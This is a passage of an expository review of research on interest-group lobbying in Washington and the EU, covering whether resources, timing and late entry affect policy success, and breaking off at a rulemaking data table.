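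A proposal can fail even when nobody organises against it, as happened with the repeal of a telephone tax. Congress had introduced the 3 per cent tax in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes a campaign against it by nearly 100 telephone companies, trade associations and consumer groups. They had money, a former White House counsel and a popular cause. The House passed the repeal in 2000 with two votes against. But Senate leaders had other priorities, the president vetoed a spending bill on unrelated grounds just as supporters were trying to attach the repeal to it, and by the next Congress the budget surplus had gone. A partial victory came six years later, when the courts ruled that the tax could not apply to long-distance calls as companies then billed them.

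The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, suggests that a longer study might have found change on more than half the issues. This is plausible, because ten of the 68 issues still unchanged after two years had changed after four, and at that rate about half of all 98 would have changed after six. But the sample leaves out proposals so hopeless that no lobbyist was spending time on them, so a new idea is less likely to succeed than the table suggests.

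Lobbying on 67 of the 98 issues had begun before the Congress in which the researchers first encountered them. On 62 of those, it also continued afterwards, so it lasted at least six years. A group that enters such a dispute late has probably missed several rounds of lobbying but can expect several more.

### Whether the richer side won

For each organisation the team collected what public records show about its money, staff and members. It then built an index of ten items for each side:

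- the number of organisations with their own lobbyist, and the number with a hired one
- total lobbying spending and total campaign contributions
- the number of former government officials lobbying for the side
- the number of subject areas in its members' lobbying reports
- the number of major advocates on the side, and the total membership of its groups
- two further indexes, one of the assets and income of businesses and one of those of other organisations

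A side that scores high on one item usually scores high on the others. But the correlation between this index and success was only 0.08 after both two and four years, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Neither figure differs reliably from zero. Having allies on *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies made no difference either.

A simpler test produced a similar result. On the 64 issues where the researchers could make the comparison, the side that spent more on lobbying won 52 per cent of the time. The side with more campaign contributions won 47 per cent of the time, and the side with more members 53 per cent. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that if money bought policy, the richer side should win 80 per cent of the time, or at least 60. With only 64 issues, a result of 52 per cent is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 40 and 64 per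 cent. This rules out the 80 per cent figure but not the 60 per cent one, so the bigger spender may still have a moderate advantage.

The link between money and success is clearer when defenders and challengers are analyzed separately. The team estimated one statistical model for 63 sides defending the status quo and another for 107 sides challenging it. Each model predicts success from several factors, including a side's resources minus those of its opponents and the position of the president's administration. The table gives the predicted chances of success after two years for sides with low (20th percentile) and high (80th percentile) relative resources, and for sides with and without the administration against them.

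| | Poorer than most rivals | Richer than most rivals | Administration not opposed | Administration opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders keep existing policy | 76% | 94% | 88% | 29% |
| Challengers win some change | 17% | 32% | 24% | 6% |

A well-resourced challenger therefore fails about two times in three, while a poorly resourced defender succeeds three times in four. For a group with a limited budget, choosing which proposals to oppose and which to promote matters more than a large increase in funds. None of the models includes the date a side entered, so they don't directly measure the effect of entering late. The results do support the prediction from vote-buying models that defending existing law is the decisive advantage.

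By the fourth year, the effect of resources had roughly halved for defenders, to a level that could be due to chance, and had vanished for challengers. Money may affect the timing of a decision more than its direction, or opponents may catch up once they see what they face. The models cannot distinguish between these explanations. They explain little of the variation in outcomes, particularly for challengers, and predict defeats better than victories.

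The administration's position matters far more than money in these models. Significant change followed within two years on seven of the 12 issues where the administration opposed the status quo, but on only one of the 18 where it defended the status quo. However, the administration took an active part in only about a third of the issues, so most groups cannot assume it will help or oppose them.

One of those issues concerned cheap AIDS drugs for Africa. The drug companies' trade association, a regular on the *Fortune* list, opposed a plan to let manufacturers make generic versions without paying a licence fee. ACT UP, a protest group with no lobbyists and, by its own account, no paid staff, supported the plan. Counting all the citizen groups on ACT UP's side narrows the gap in resources, but the companies' side still had more. Congress dropped the plan from a trade bill that was likely to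 pass, and President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order.

Victories won this way can be short-lived. In 1997 Clinton's Interior Department restricted the land that mining companies could use for processing ore, and for several years the industry won only a small exemption from Congress. President Bush's appointees then withdrew the restriction. After many years of pressure from labour unions, the Clinton administration issued new rules on workplace injuries following the November 2000 election, but the Republican Congress revoked them within months.

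### Why money and success are only loosely linked

Baumgartner and colleagues think that resources matter but that their effects tend to cancel out. Rich organisations are often on both sides of an issue. When one powerful group pushes for change, others mobilise to stop it, as models of counteractive lobbying predict. Rich groups also team up with poor ones. The telephone companies, for example, paid for their entire campaign and recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to represent it in public. Everyone on a side gets the same outcome, so when a side includes both rich and poor groups, any one member's budget is bound to be a poor guide to who wins.

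This second point explains why individual organisations' budgets predict so little. It cannot by itself explain why each side's combined resources also predict so little, because adding up the budgets already accounts for the mixing. That result depends on the two sides being about equally strong.

On the 80 issues with organised groups on at least two sides, resources for and against change were correlated at a little over 0.4. They tended to rise together, but one side's resources account for less than a fifth of the variation in the other's. The researchers treat two sides as evenly matched when their scores on the index are within one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of each other. By that standard, all but 19 issues were balanced. The standard is loose for small disputes because a few very large coalitions increase the standard deviation, so two small sides can count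 as matched even if one has several times the staff and money of the other.

The 19 lopsided issues best show what a large advantage achieves. Where defenders were much richer, they kept the existing policy on six issues out of seven. Where challengers were much richer, they got some change on five out of twelve. Baumgartner and colleagues take this to show that the wealthier side tends to win unequal fights. But five out of twelve is 42 per cent, and policy changed on 40 per cent of all 80 issues, so in these few cases a large advantage in resources hardly helped those who wanted change.

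Makers of high-performance computers were among the rich challengers that failed. Intel, IBM, Dell, Microsoft and others asked Congress to loosen export limits, arguing that the rules were out of date and that foreign firms sold equivalent machines. No one disputed the purpose of the limits, which was to keep hostile states from using the computers to design nuclear weapons. Members of the Senate Armed Services Committee did not want to look weak on defence, and the companies made no progress.

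The index also counts what an organisation owns and spends in total, rather than what it commits to the issue, because lobbying reports do not break spending down by issue. A company with a hundred lobbyists raises its side's score by the same amount whether it puts two of them on the issue or fifty. Errors like this usually make a real relationship look weaker than it is. And since a lobby with a secure head start may spend little, as in the contest models, a weak correlation would be expected both if money were unimportant and if outcomes depended mostly on influence built up earlier.

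### What existing policy already contains

A third explanation concerns that earlier influence. Nearly all lobbying is about changing existing policies, which reflect who won in previous rounds. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of student loans. Banks were far better organised than students and had long ago secured a system in which they collected fees while the government guaranteed repayment. The next change could go either way, since the banks already had most of what they could reasonably ask for. A study of changes would show the banks both winning and losing, but would not show that they started from a very favourable position.

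If this is right, part of an industry's head start is that existing law already favours it. A late entrant then has to overcome both the industry's lobby and the ordinary difficulty of changing any policy. The argument is hard to test with the 98 issues because the data record how policy changed but not how favourable it was to begin with. It is also weaker for new subjects, where there have been no earlier contests and there may be no existing rule.

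The sale of prescription drugs over the internet was a new subject, and it drew seven separate sides, more than any other of the 98 issues in the sample. Three sides wanted different kinds of federal regulation, two thought that the states or existing law could cope, and two were protecting interests of their own. The researchers suggest that so many positions survived because the people working on the subject had not yet settled into familiar camps. Members introduced bills in three successive Congresses, but none passed. The lack of settled camps made it easy for groups to enter the debate but hard to assemble a majority, and the result was the same as if one strong lobby had blocked every bill.

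In older fields the obstacle is often shared knowledge. Lobbyists, officials and congressional staff who have worked on a subject for decades know its history and one another's arguments, so when someone tries to recast the issue, the others quickly point out what has been left out. The companies selling computers could say that the question was about exports and jobs, but everyone else involved knew that it was also about nuclear weapons. This shared knowledge protects existing policy against clever presentation by either side. A newcomer has to learn a great deal before experienced people take its proposals seriously, but once it has, a richer opponent cannot easily dismiss its facts.

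### What the sample leaves out

Baumgartner and colleagues compared their 98 issues with the problems that Americans named as most important in Gallup polls, to see which problems had drawn little or no lobbying. The public most often named crime and the economy, while the lobbyists' issues most often concerned health and the environment. The 98 issues included a campaign to ban the trade in bear organs but nothing on raising the minimum wage or expanding unemployment benefits.

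The organisations that supplied the issues were also richer than the other participants. Businesses, trade associations and professional associations made up 74 per cent of them, but only 48 per cent of all major participants. Citizen groups, which represent a cause and have no direct tie to a business or profession, made up 15 per cent of the organisations that supplied the issues and 26 per cent of all major participants. They were thus much more prominent in disputes than in choosing what the disputes were about.

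The sample also includes few narrow regulatory matters, because the researchers interviewed people in government relations offices, who deal mainly with Congress. Lawyers and engineers who do not think of themselves as lobbyists and need not register do much of a company's work on regulations. A firm trying to change one technical clause in a draft rule might have no opponent, so the shortage of such cases probably makes Washington look more competitive than it is.

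### Business with and without an opponent

In *Assessing business advantage in Washington lobbying*, Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2015) returned to the book's 98 issues to examine how business fared against different opponents. They classed each side by the kind of group that dominated it, and counted unions with citizen groups because both often speak for ordinary people. Business was less likely than citizen interests to achieve its goals when it faced opposition, but much more likely than other advocates to do so when unopposed.

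Business faced citizen interests on 23 issues and had no opposition on nine. With so few cases, the way a researcher classifies the sides affects the results. The book, using a narrower definition, had found 16 issues on which business alone faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations. Business won nine of these and its opponents won seven. In a separate count of 11 issues on which business faced unions, business won nine. Together, the two studies suggest that citizen groups could roughly match business when they openly opposed it, but that unions, at least in those years, could not.

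The results also depend on when outcomes are counted. Five of the 23 contests were among the ten most prominent issues in the sample. In 2000, citizen groups were getting what they wanted on two of them, the estate tax and a proposed nuclear waste storage site, while business had prevailed on trade with China and petrol prices. By 2002, policy on the first two had changed in favour of business, which had also won the fifth contest, on drug coverage for the elderly. Citizen groups had achieved both early successes by blocking a change, and these lasted until a new president sided with business.

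The nine unopposed issues are the most interesting for a late entrant, because an industry loses the advantage of being unopposed when even one serious opponent appears. If opposition causes the difference in success, the first group to contest an issue may achieve more than the fifth or the tenth. Late entrants have some opportunity to be early opponents, since many issues attract few groups. *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons* (Baumgartner and Leech, 2001) analysed more than 19,000 lobbying reports and found that the median issue involved only 15 interest groups, while a few issues involved far more.

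But opponents choose which requests to oppose, and they may leave business alone when a request is harmless, popular or certain to succeed. In those cases their opposition would change nothing. Other requests may go unopposed because they are favours for single companies, too small for anyone to notice. Hojnacki and colleagues found that only three of the nine cases involved private benefits of this sort, but they add that a sample with more regulatory issues would have contained more. The nine cases show that business does very well when left alone, but it remains uncertain how much of that success an opponent could have prevented.

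Being unopposed helped some lobbyists, but across the whole sample it was a good predictor of failure, because potential opponents rarely bother to fight a proposal that is unlikely to advance. A lack of resistance to an advocacy group's new bill is therefore probably a bad sign, though a company that meets none may already have the votes.

No advocacy group can afford to oppose everything. Hojnacki, Berry and colleagues observe in an article for the website Good Authority that business can also prevail over opponents who "can't fight every battle". The American Petroleum Institute had about 270 staff and a budget of 42 million dollars, all of it for petroleum. The average citizen group in the 98 disputes spent about 178,000 dollars on lobbying, compared with roughly a million for the average company, and spread the money over more subjects. Such a group does best to look for issues on which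 it would be the only opponent, but these are often too dull to appeal to its donors.

### How officials choose which side to join

Allies inside government were among the few assets associated with success in the 98 disputes. Committee chairs, senior minority members of committees and the political appointees who run departments helped most consistently, though the correlations were small (0.10 to 0.18). Leech and colleagues give the example of credit unions, which are non-profit savings institutions owned by their members. Banks had tried for decades to stop them from taking customers outside their original workplaces. Although the banks had far more money, the credit unions usually won, with a friendly small-town image and a federal agency whose purpose was to keep them stable.

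The evidence on the most senior allies, meaning party leaders and the White House, is inconsistent. *Partners in Advocacy* (Mahoney and Baumgartner 2014) cites the published book as showing that the side with more high-level officials won 78 per cent of the time, but the manuscript the team submitted in 2008 gives 45 per cent, based on 31 issues. These figures cannot both be right if they use the same measure. The results for the administration's position deserve more weight because they rest on a fuller model and a simple count of outcomes.

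Even a firm correlation between allies and success would not prove that allies cause victories. Mahoney and Baumgartner argue that busy officials take the lead where they expect to win. These officials look at a position's total support and which prominent colleagues have already joined, and pay little attention to the wealth of any one lobby that asks for help. Some of the correlation must therefore come from officials picking likely winners.

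A small newcomer can therefore make up for its own weakness by joining or helping to build a side that looks strong. The sulphur limits came about this way. Environmental groups and car manufacturers both wanted cleaner petrol, and a new report showed that cleaner petrol would reduce emissions much more than redesigning engines would. The oil refiners who opposed the limits had trouble answering the report. The rule survived the change of president in 2001, and the Bush administration later extended it to diesel. Unlike the mining restriction, the rule had a wealthy industry among its supporters.

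Recruiting the first official is the difficult part, because no others have joined yet. Publicity may help less than expected. Mahoney and Baumgartner report that, other things being equal, officials avoid leading on issues with very heavy news coverage or extreme partisan conflict. A newcomer with no contacts often relies mainly on publicity, which could put off the legislators it most needs. In the 98 disputes, salience was only weakly related to whether policy changed.

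### Other evidence on who gets policy changed

A much larger study, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014), seems at first to contradict these findings. It compared the outcomes of 1,779 proposed policy changes, which pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002, with the views of average and affluent citizens and the positions of powerful interest groups. Affluent citizens and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had little or none. Mass-membership groups had about half as much influence as business groups.

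The interest-group result conflicts less with the 98 disputes than it appears to. Gilens and Page subtracted the number of powerful groups opposed to a proposal from the number in favour, whereas the smaller study counted *Fortune* lobbies on one side only, and that count predicted nothing. Gilens and Page also covered only issues that pollsters thought worth asking about, which leaves out obscure disputes. Like the smaller study, theirs found a strong bias towards the status quo, and even large majorities of the public usually failed to get the changes they favoured.

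Critics have concentrated on the claim about rich and average citizens. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, pointed out that the two groups agreed on about 90 per cent of the proposals. On the 185 proposals where their majorities disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent. Such frequent agreement makes it difficult to separate the two groups' influence statistically. This objection does not apply to the finding about organised groups, which is more relevant here.

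McKay (2012), in *Negative Lobbying and Policy Outcomes*, estimated the defender's advantage from interviews with 776 lobbyists about 77 proposals. By her estimate, it took about three and a half lobbyists in favour of a proposal to offset one against it. The vote-buying model also predicts an advantage for the defender, though its ratios compared what each side would be willing to pay rather than numbers of lobbyists. The interviews date from the early 1980s, and the estimate assumes that lobbyists are interchangeable, although a defender that knows it is safe may send only one.

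Evidence on the persistence of lobbying bears more directly on late entry. Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2014), in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, followed American listed companies from 1998 to 2006. Only about a tenth of them lobbied in a given year, mostly large ones, but a company that lobbied one year had a 92 per cent chance of lobbying the next. If that chance were the same for every company and every year, two-thirds of the companies lobbying today would lobby in every one of the next five years. The economists attribute part of this persistence to the cost of getting started, such as finding lobbyists and learning how Washington works. Size alone could explain some of it, since a large company has reasons to lobby every year.

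One study looked at how companies responded when the annual limit on H-1B visas, which let employers bring in skilled foreign workers, fell sharply in 2004. The companies that began lobbying on immigration in response were mainly ones that depended on these visas and already lobbied on other matters. Few were new to lobbying. An established lobby can thus turn to a new subject quickly because it has already paid the up-front costs of lobbying, and a group formed for that subject may fall behind opponents who took it up later.

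## European surveys and meeting records on early and late lobbying

The Washington studies could not separate the effect of arriving late from the effect of having little money. Covid-19 gave European researchers an unusual chance to do so in the spring of 2020, when thousands of organisations had a reason to start lobbying on the same new subject within a few weeks. In *Is there a first mover advantage in lobbying?*, Crepaz, Hanegraaff and Junk (2023) used a survey of interest groups in ten European polities to test whether groups that started lobbying sooner had more influence.

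### Early lobbying on Covid-19

In *Viral Lobbying*, Crepaz, Junk and colleagues (2022) explain how the survey, part of a larger project, worked in seven countries and at European Union level. For each country they listed about 700 organisations, with roughly equal numbers of business associations, professional associations, unions, cause groups and large firms. In June and July 2020 they sent a questionnaire to 5,945 organisations, and 22.7 per cent completed it. Respondents gave the week and month of their political activity, how many full-time staff they had working on public affairs, how badly the pandemic had affected them, and how much influence they thought they had had.

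Crepaz, Hanegraaff and Junk found that timing was an important predictor of influence, but that groups hardly affected by a new policy did not benefit from lobbying early as affected groups did. This may have been because officials wanted to know what a lockdown would do to hotels or hospitals, and a group without such knowledge had little to offer by lobbying early. The researchers had also expected early lobbying to help well-resourced groups most, and they report that the advantage differed with the number of staff.

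European governments made decisions very fast at the start of the pandemic. On 10 March 2020 only five European countries had closed their schools, and by 27 March almost all had. In mid-March most had no income support for people put out of work by the pandemic, but by mid-April all did. BusinessEurope, a federation of national employers' associations, published its demands on 16 March, five days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. An association that needed six weeks to consult its members would have been commenting on a programme already in operation.

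Crepaz and colleagues found that badly affected organisations and those with many policy staff were more likely to lobby, began sooner and lobbied more intensely. NGOs and citizen groups lagged behind business on two of these three measures. Part of the delay occurs because an organisation has to agree on a position before it can argue for it.

Such differences can make early lobbying look effective when it isn't. Suppose that 60 of 100 well-staffed groups lobby in the first month, but only 20 of 100 poorly staffed ones do. Suppose also that well-staffed groups succeed half the time and poorly staffed groups a fifth of the time, regardless of when they start. Of the 80 early groups, 34 succeed, or 43 per cent. Of the 120 late ones, 36 succeed, or 30 per cent. The early groups' success rate is 13 points higher, even though timing has no effect.

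Comparing groups of similar size would remove this error, and the survey recorded the staff numbers needed to do so. Other differences are harder to control for. Eady and Rasmussen (2022), in *The Unequal Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Political Interest Representation*, note that governments reached out to interest groups for their expertise. A group that a ministry telephones in the first week will count as early and will probably have influence, but both result from the ministry's opinion of it. The group earned that opinion before the pandemic, so it is a head start in the sense of the contest models.

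The survey also relies on groups to judge their own influence. Those that lobbied in the first days of a lockdown may well credit themselves with decisions that the government would have taken anyway. More than three-quarters of the organisations did not respond, perhaps including many that were too stretched to lobby early or to fill in a questionnaire. Crepaz and colleagues note that respondents varied widely in staff and in how badly the pandemic had hit them. This is reassuring, although it doesn't show that the organisations that did not respond had the same experience.

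It is unclear how far the result applies outside an emergency. Most of the Washington disputes lasted for years, so a group that missed the first month could still take part in nearly everything that mattered. The pandemic also closed government buildings between March and May, which probably favoured lobbyists who already had officials' telephone numbers. Starting a few weeks late therefore probably hurt a group more in 2020 than it usually would.

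The delay was also mild. All the organisations in the survey existed before the pandemic, and the late ones were only weeks or months late to a single subject. The survey has no case comparable to a group founded after its opponents have spent ten years getting to know a ministry.

### Who follows whom to the Commissioners

A second source of evidence is meeting records, which don't rely on self-reporting. The European Commission is the EU's executive and drafts its laws. In *Who leads the band?*, Berkhout and Hanegraaff analysed lobbyists' meetings with Commissioners and their senior staff between 2014 and 2024 to see which kinds of groups tend to have meetings directly after which others.

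The method, vector autoregression, predicts several quantities at once from the recent past of all of them. One equation predicts the number of business meetings in the next period from the recent numbers of business and NGO meetings, and another predicts the number of NGO meetings from the same data. If including recent business meetings makes the NGO forecast more accurate than using the NGOs' own recent meetings alone, then business leads and NGOs follow.

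An example with invented numbers illustrates such a result. Suppose business meetings on an issue each month equal 4 plus 0.6 times the previous month's business meetings. NGO meetings equal 1, plus 0.4 times the previous month's NGO meetings, plus 0.1 times the previous month's business meetings. Ten extra business meetings in one month would then lead to 15 further business meetings over time, with six in the next month, between three and four in the month after, and so on. They would also lead to about four extra NGO meetings. Ten extra NGO meetings would lead to about seven further NGO meetings and no extra business meetings.

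Berkhout and Hanegraaff found that business lobbying drives more business lobbying, while NGOs follow only sometimes and rarely lead. They also found that the business share grows as more groups join an issue.

Berkhout and Hanegraaff think that a growing fight in Brussels mostly draws in well-organised insiders who broadly agree with those already there. This contradicts the common advice that the weaker side should attract more participants. Political scientists have long expected that side to gain as a fight grows, because newcomers shift the balance and the public starts to notice. Many of the insiders who join in Brussels are now single companies. Using almost 14,000 lobby contacts, Hanegraaff, Poletti and Aizenberg found that individual firms have become the dominant lobbyists in the EU, while the associations that used to speak for them have declined. Several firms can therefore press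 the same demand in separate meetings.

A forecast cannot establish that one group's meeting caused another's. If the Commission announces a plan, companies with offices in Brussels may ask for meetings that week and NGOs a month later, so business will appear to lead even though both were reacting to the announcement. Officials also choose whom to see, so the order of meetings partly reflects their choices. NGOs that rarely lead in meetings with Commissioners may also have been first elsewhere, for instance in the press. The pattern is good evidence that NGOs come later to high-level meetings, but it does not show whether coming later puts them at a disadvantage.

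### Why business often loses once the Commission has made a proposal

In the best-known European study of lobbying outcomes, the results favour the NGOs. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, examined 70 laws that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. In 95 interviews, Commission officials identified 112 points of dispute and the 1,043 lobbying positions that organisations had taken on them. The officials placed each position on a scale from 0 to 100, along with the final outcome and the policy that would have resulted if the EU had failed to agree.

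A lobby's score is the distance from its position to the no-agreement point (what would have happened without a law) minus the distance from its position to the outcome. In a dispute over car tyre noise, tyre and car manufacturers wanted no tighter limits (0), which was also the no-agreement point. Environmental groups wanted a strict limit for all tyres (100), and the outcome was 75. The environmental groups scored 100 − 25 = 75, and the manufacturers scored 0 − 75 = −75.

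Over all the disputes, 65 per cent of citizen groups gained and 12 per cent lost. Among business lobbies 39 per cent gained and 44 per cent lost. The average scores varied a good deal with the kind of dispute:

| | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| All disputes | −1.8 | 25.2 |
| Lobbies far apart | −8.7 | 28.1 |
| Lobbies close together | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Parliament has an equal say with governments | −2.6 | 30.8 |
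| Parliament is only consulted | 23.6 | 14.1 |

Business came close to breaking even on average, with a score of −1.8, but did much worse than citizen groups. Some of the gap comes from the way the score works. About 36 per cent of business lobbies wanted exactly what would have happened without a law, so they could score no higher than zero. But Dür and colleagues report that leaving such groups out did not change their findings.

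Their explanation is that the Commission gains standing and powers by producing laws and has little money to hand out in most fields, so it regulates. Because a failed proposal is embarrassing, it mostly proposes what it expects to pass. In one count of 125 proposals from 2008, 108 became law and only eight lapsed or were withdrawn. In the Washington sample, by contrast, policy on most issues had not changed after four years. Defending the status quo is a stronger position when policy is unlikely to change than when a law is coming and only its strictness is undecided.

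A citizen group that joins late, after the Commission has published a proposal, therefore often has a powerful ally in the Commission already, and usually one in Parliament too. Parliament has to agree to the law under the ordinary legislative procedure, which the EU later used for its AI Act. Citizen groups can also reach members of Parliament more easily than they can reach national governments.

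The finding that business does worse when there is more conflict is compatible with the meeting records, in which a growing crowd of lobbyists helps business, because Dür and colleagues measured conflict by the spread of positions. Five lobbies at 0 and five at 100 give a spread (standard deviation) of about 53. If ten more companies join at 0, the spread falls to about 44. Like-minded firms can thus enlarge a dispute without producing the kind of conflict in which business does badly. An NGO that takes up an issue nobody else is contesting increases the spread a great deal. On the 39 disputes where no citizen group was active, business scored 7.7, well above its overall average.

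In *From REACH to the Regulation of Financial Services*, Marshall, Dür and Bernhagen consider three objections to their own finding. The first is that the study begins too late, because business may succeed earlier, while the Commission is deciding what to propose. They reply that business strongly opposed many of the proposals, so it cannot have controlled that stage. This shows that business failed to stop these proposals, but the sample, like any sample of live disputes, leaves out those that business did stop.

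The choice of cases probably also favours citizen groups. All but six of the proposals had to have appeared in at least two of five leading newspapers or news services, so the sample contains few of the obscure matters on which business tends to face no opponent. Dür, Marshall and Bernhagen conclude in their later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, that business is no more influential than other interests. This claim is more cautious, and easier to defend, than the claim that business is less successful.

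In the 2015 study by Dür and colleagues, citizen groups employed more people than business associations did (leaving aside individual firms), though staff figures were available for only slightly more than half of the organisations. Staff size did not predict success. But a new group with three employees may also lack the permanent Brussels office and the standing with Parliament that the established environmental groups had, so the study gives little reason to expect it to do as well.

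### Money and public support in climate policy

In six disputes over EU climate policy, money did go with success. De Bruycker and Colli (2023), in *Affluence, congruence, and lobbying success in EU climate policy*, identified 157 interest groups from news coverage and a survey of lobbyists, and could establish a clear position for 109 of them. They looked up each group's annual lobbying budget in the EU's register and used opinion polls to find what share of Europeans agreed with it. Their model gives these chances of success:

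| | Chance of getting the preferred outcome |
|---|---|
| Lobbying budget up to €100,000 | 71% |
| Lobbying budget of €1 million or more | 87% |
| 40% of the public agrees | 34% |
| 60% of the public agrees | 85% |

Public agreement makes a much larger difference than a budget ten times as large. On air quality, for example, 28 per cent of the public agreed with the farm lobby Copa-Cogeca, while 58 per cent agreed with Friends of the Earth Europe. A challenger with little money but a popular cause seems to have excellent prospects.

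The estimates are less reliable than their precision suggests. De Bruycker and Colli counted every group that wanted stricter policy as successful if the EU adopted any binding measure on the issue, which it did on five of the six. A company that publicly accepted a directive but privately got it weakened would count as a winner or a loser based on its public position. Everyone on the same side of an issue also gets the same result, so six issues can yield at most twelve separate outcomes, however many groups were active. The data therefore cannot be used to explain differences in success between environmental groups on the same side of an issue.

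De Bruycker and Colli also asked the surveyed lobbyists which groups had been influential. The lobbyists were more likely to name groups with larger budgets, but not groups with more public support. De Bruycker and Colli infer that officials respond to public opinion directly, regardless of who lobbies for it. If so, a popular late entrant may see its policy adopted even if its lobbying made little difference.

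Groups whose budgets grew between 2012 and 2017 also did better. This could mean that a group can catch up by expanding during a contest, or equally that donors and members give more to groups that are winning.

### What one side's strength does to the other

The studies so far score each organisation separately, but a group that doubles its effort may gain nothing if its opponent does the same. Egerod and Junk (2022), in *Competitive lobbying in the influence production process*, tried to measure this interdependence on 50 policy issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They sorted the groups active on each issue into those for and against change, and recorded which side got its way.

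Egerod and Junk took their theory from the economist Gary Becker. When one camp becomes better at applying pressure, the other responds by pressing harder. If the second camp can respond fully, the balance between them hardly changes. If it has run out of money or needs a year to find allies, the first camp keeps its advantage. Egerod and Junk argue that most of what makes a lobby strong is slow to change, including its staff, the size of its camp and the kinds of groups within it.

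To estimate the effect they used a spatial model, a technique that geographers developed for places that affect their neighbours. Here the "neighbour" of a camp is its opponent on the same issue. In simplified form the model is

camp's success = ρ × opponent's success + effects of the camp's own traits + chance,

where a negative ρ means that one camp's success comes at the other's expense. Egerod and Junk estimate ρ at about −0.65. Any trait that helps one camp then harms the other through this link. A 25 per cent increase in a camp's relative size goes with a rise of 16 percentage points in its own chance of success and a fall of about 9.5 points in its opponent's. A comparable increase in the variety of groups in the camp goes with a rise of 12.5 points and a fall of about 7.

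Some of this pattern follows from how Egerod and Junk scored success. A camp got a 1 if the outcome matched its goal and a 0 if it matched its opponent's, so when one camp won, the other had to lose. Before they allowed for the camps' traits, the link between opponents' results was −0.98, about what the scoring alone would produce. The finding that larger and more varied camps won more often is more informative, but the causation could be reversed, since groups like to join a camp that looks likely to win.

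Dür and colleagues found that having more lobbies on one's side did not help and may have hurt slightly. Their result probably differs from Egerod and Junk's because they counted allies, whereas Egerod and Junk measured a camp's share of all the groups active on the issue. Big disputes attract many groups to both sides, so ten allies may be a large majority or a small minority. The share is the better guide for a late entrant. Joining nine allies against ninety opponents changes the balance very little, while the second group to join a neglected side doubles that side's size.

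The study also suggests that arriving second can sometimes help. Egerod and Junk examined companies in 19 jurisdictions that asked their governments for anti-dumping duties, which are tariffs on imports judged to be unfairly cheap. Among makers of the same product, one company's success was associated with slightly less protection for the others, but across all products, companies making the same product tended to win together. Egerod and Junk think the first success sets a precedent that later applicants can cite, which would make their case easier than the pioneer's. The effects are very small, however, and companies making the same product may win together because some products face more dumping than others.

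### Separating lateness from what comes with it

Only the pandemic survey and the records of Commissioner meetings show the order in which groups acted, and only the survey connects that order with influence. The other European studies compare groups by their side of the dispute, budget, allies or public support. Their findings offer some encouragement to an advocacy group that arrives late with a large budget and a popular proposal, but they do not measure how much the delay has reduced its influence.

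Timing and resources are also hard to separate because resources partly determine timing. A group that already has policy staff can prepare a position paper within a week, as BusinessEurope did. If this is how staff create influence, it makes little sense to ask whether money or speed matters more, because the money works by making the group faster. The timing of funding matters in practice, because a donation that pays for two analysts before a crisis lets a group start early, while the same donation three months afterwards does not.

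A restaurant association in March 2020 was directly affected and had information the government needed. Many public-interest organisations speak for people other than themselves, and officials may not regard them as affected in the same way. If the finding about affected groups holds outside the pandemic, these organisations gain less than an industry does by moving first, and so lose less by moving late. They might gain more influence by recruiting people whom the policy directly affects, such as patients or employees, even if that takes another month.

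## What the records of agency rulemaking show

If officials value early lobbyists for what they know about their own industry, early lobbying should work best in regulatory agencies, because much of an agency's work is finding out what firms can do and what it would cost them. American agencies keep a file on each rule, called a docket, which holds the comments and sometimes a log of earlier letters, calls and meetings. Researchers can use these files to reconstruct who approached an agency, when, and what the agency then changed.

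### Why an agency is a different place to lobby

Congress has often already required a rule by the time an agency starts writing it. In 1990 it told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit toxic air emissions from more than 100 categories of industry in under a decade. Until then, large plants had faced almost no federal limits on these emissions. Companies could argue about how strict each rule should be, but EPA had no authority to leave things as they were. As with the European Commission's proposals, companies therefore had less to gain from defending the status quo than they usually do in Congress.

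The public also pays little attention. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) studied 90 of these air-toxics rules, for industries from boat building to coke ovens. Major newspapers covered only 12 of them individually, in 32 articles over 19 years. The arguments were mostly technical. For each industry, EPA had to set numerical limits based on the results of the best-performing 12 per cent of existing plants. That required data on equipment, materials and costs, much of which only the companies had.

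The law helps outsiders somewhat by requiring an agency that issues a rule to respond to the significant comments it received. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) examines the legal foundations of this requirement. If the agency arbitrarily dismisses a serious point, a court can send the rule back. Agency lawyers therefore have to consider how a judge would read their reply even to an unknown group, whose letter a member of Congress could ignore.

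The courts have also unintentionally made the comment period less important than it looks, by requiring an agency to publish a new proposal and take comments again if the final rule differs too much from the original proposal. Staff so try to have the rule nearly finished before they propose it, and much of the real discussion takes place earlier, when the agency doesn't have to keep a public record of its contacts. E. Donald Elliott, a former EPA general counsel, compared notice and comment to Kabuki theatre, a stylised display of something that happens elsewhere.

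### From the first draft to the lawsuit

EPA issued 66 of the 90 rules under court orders, after somebody had sued it for missing a deadline set by Congress. Wagner and colleagues believe that environmental groups brought most or all of these suits. A deadline suit is cheap and nearly always succeeds, because the plaintiff only has to show that a legal deadline has passed. The suit makes the agency act but doesn't determine what the rule will require.

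On average, EPA then spent a little under four years drafting a rule. In that time it commissioned more than 20 studies from contractors, had 86 exchanges with companies through formal requests for information, and had 84 informal contacts with industry. About a third of the informal contacts were calls and meetings, and EPA initiated more than a third of the written ones. State regulators averaged nine contacts with the agency in this period and public-interest groups averaged 0.7, so public-interest groups had none on at least three rules in ten.

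After EPA published a proposed rule, anyone could comment, usually for 60 to 90 days. Latecomers usually enter at this stage, if at all. Industry sent an average of 35 comments per rule, 81 per cent of the total, while public-interest groups sent an average of 2.4. No public-interest group commented on 52 per cent of the rules.

| Stage | Industry | Public-interest groups |
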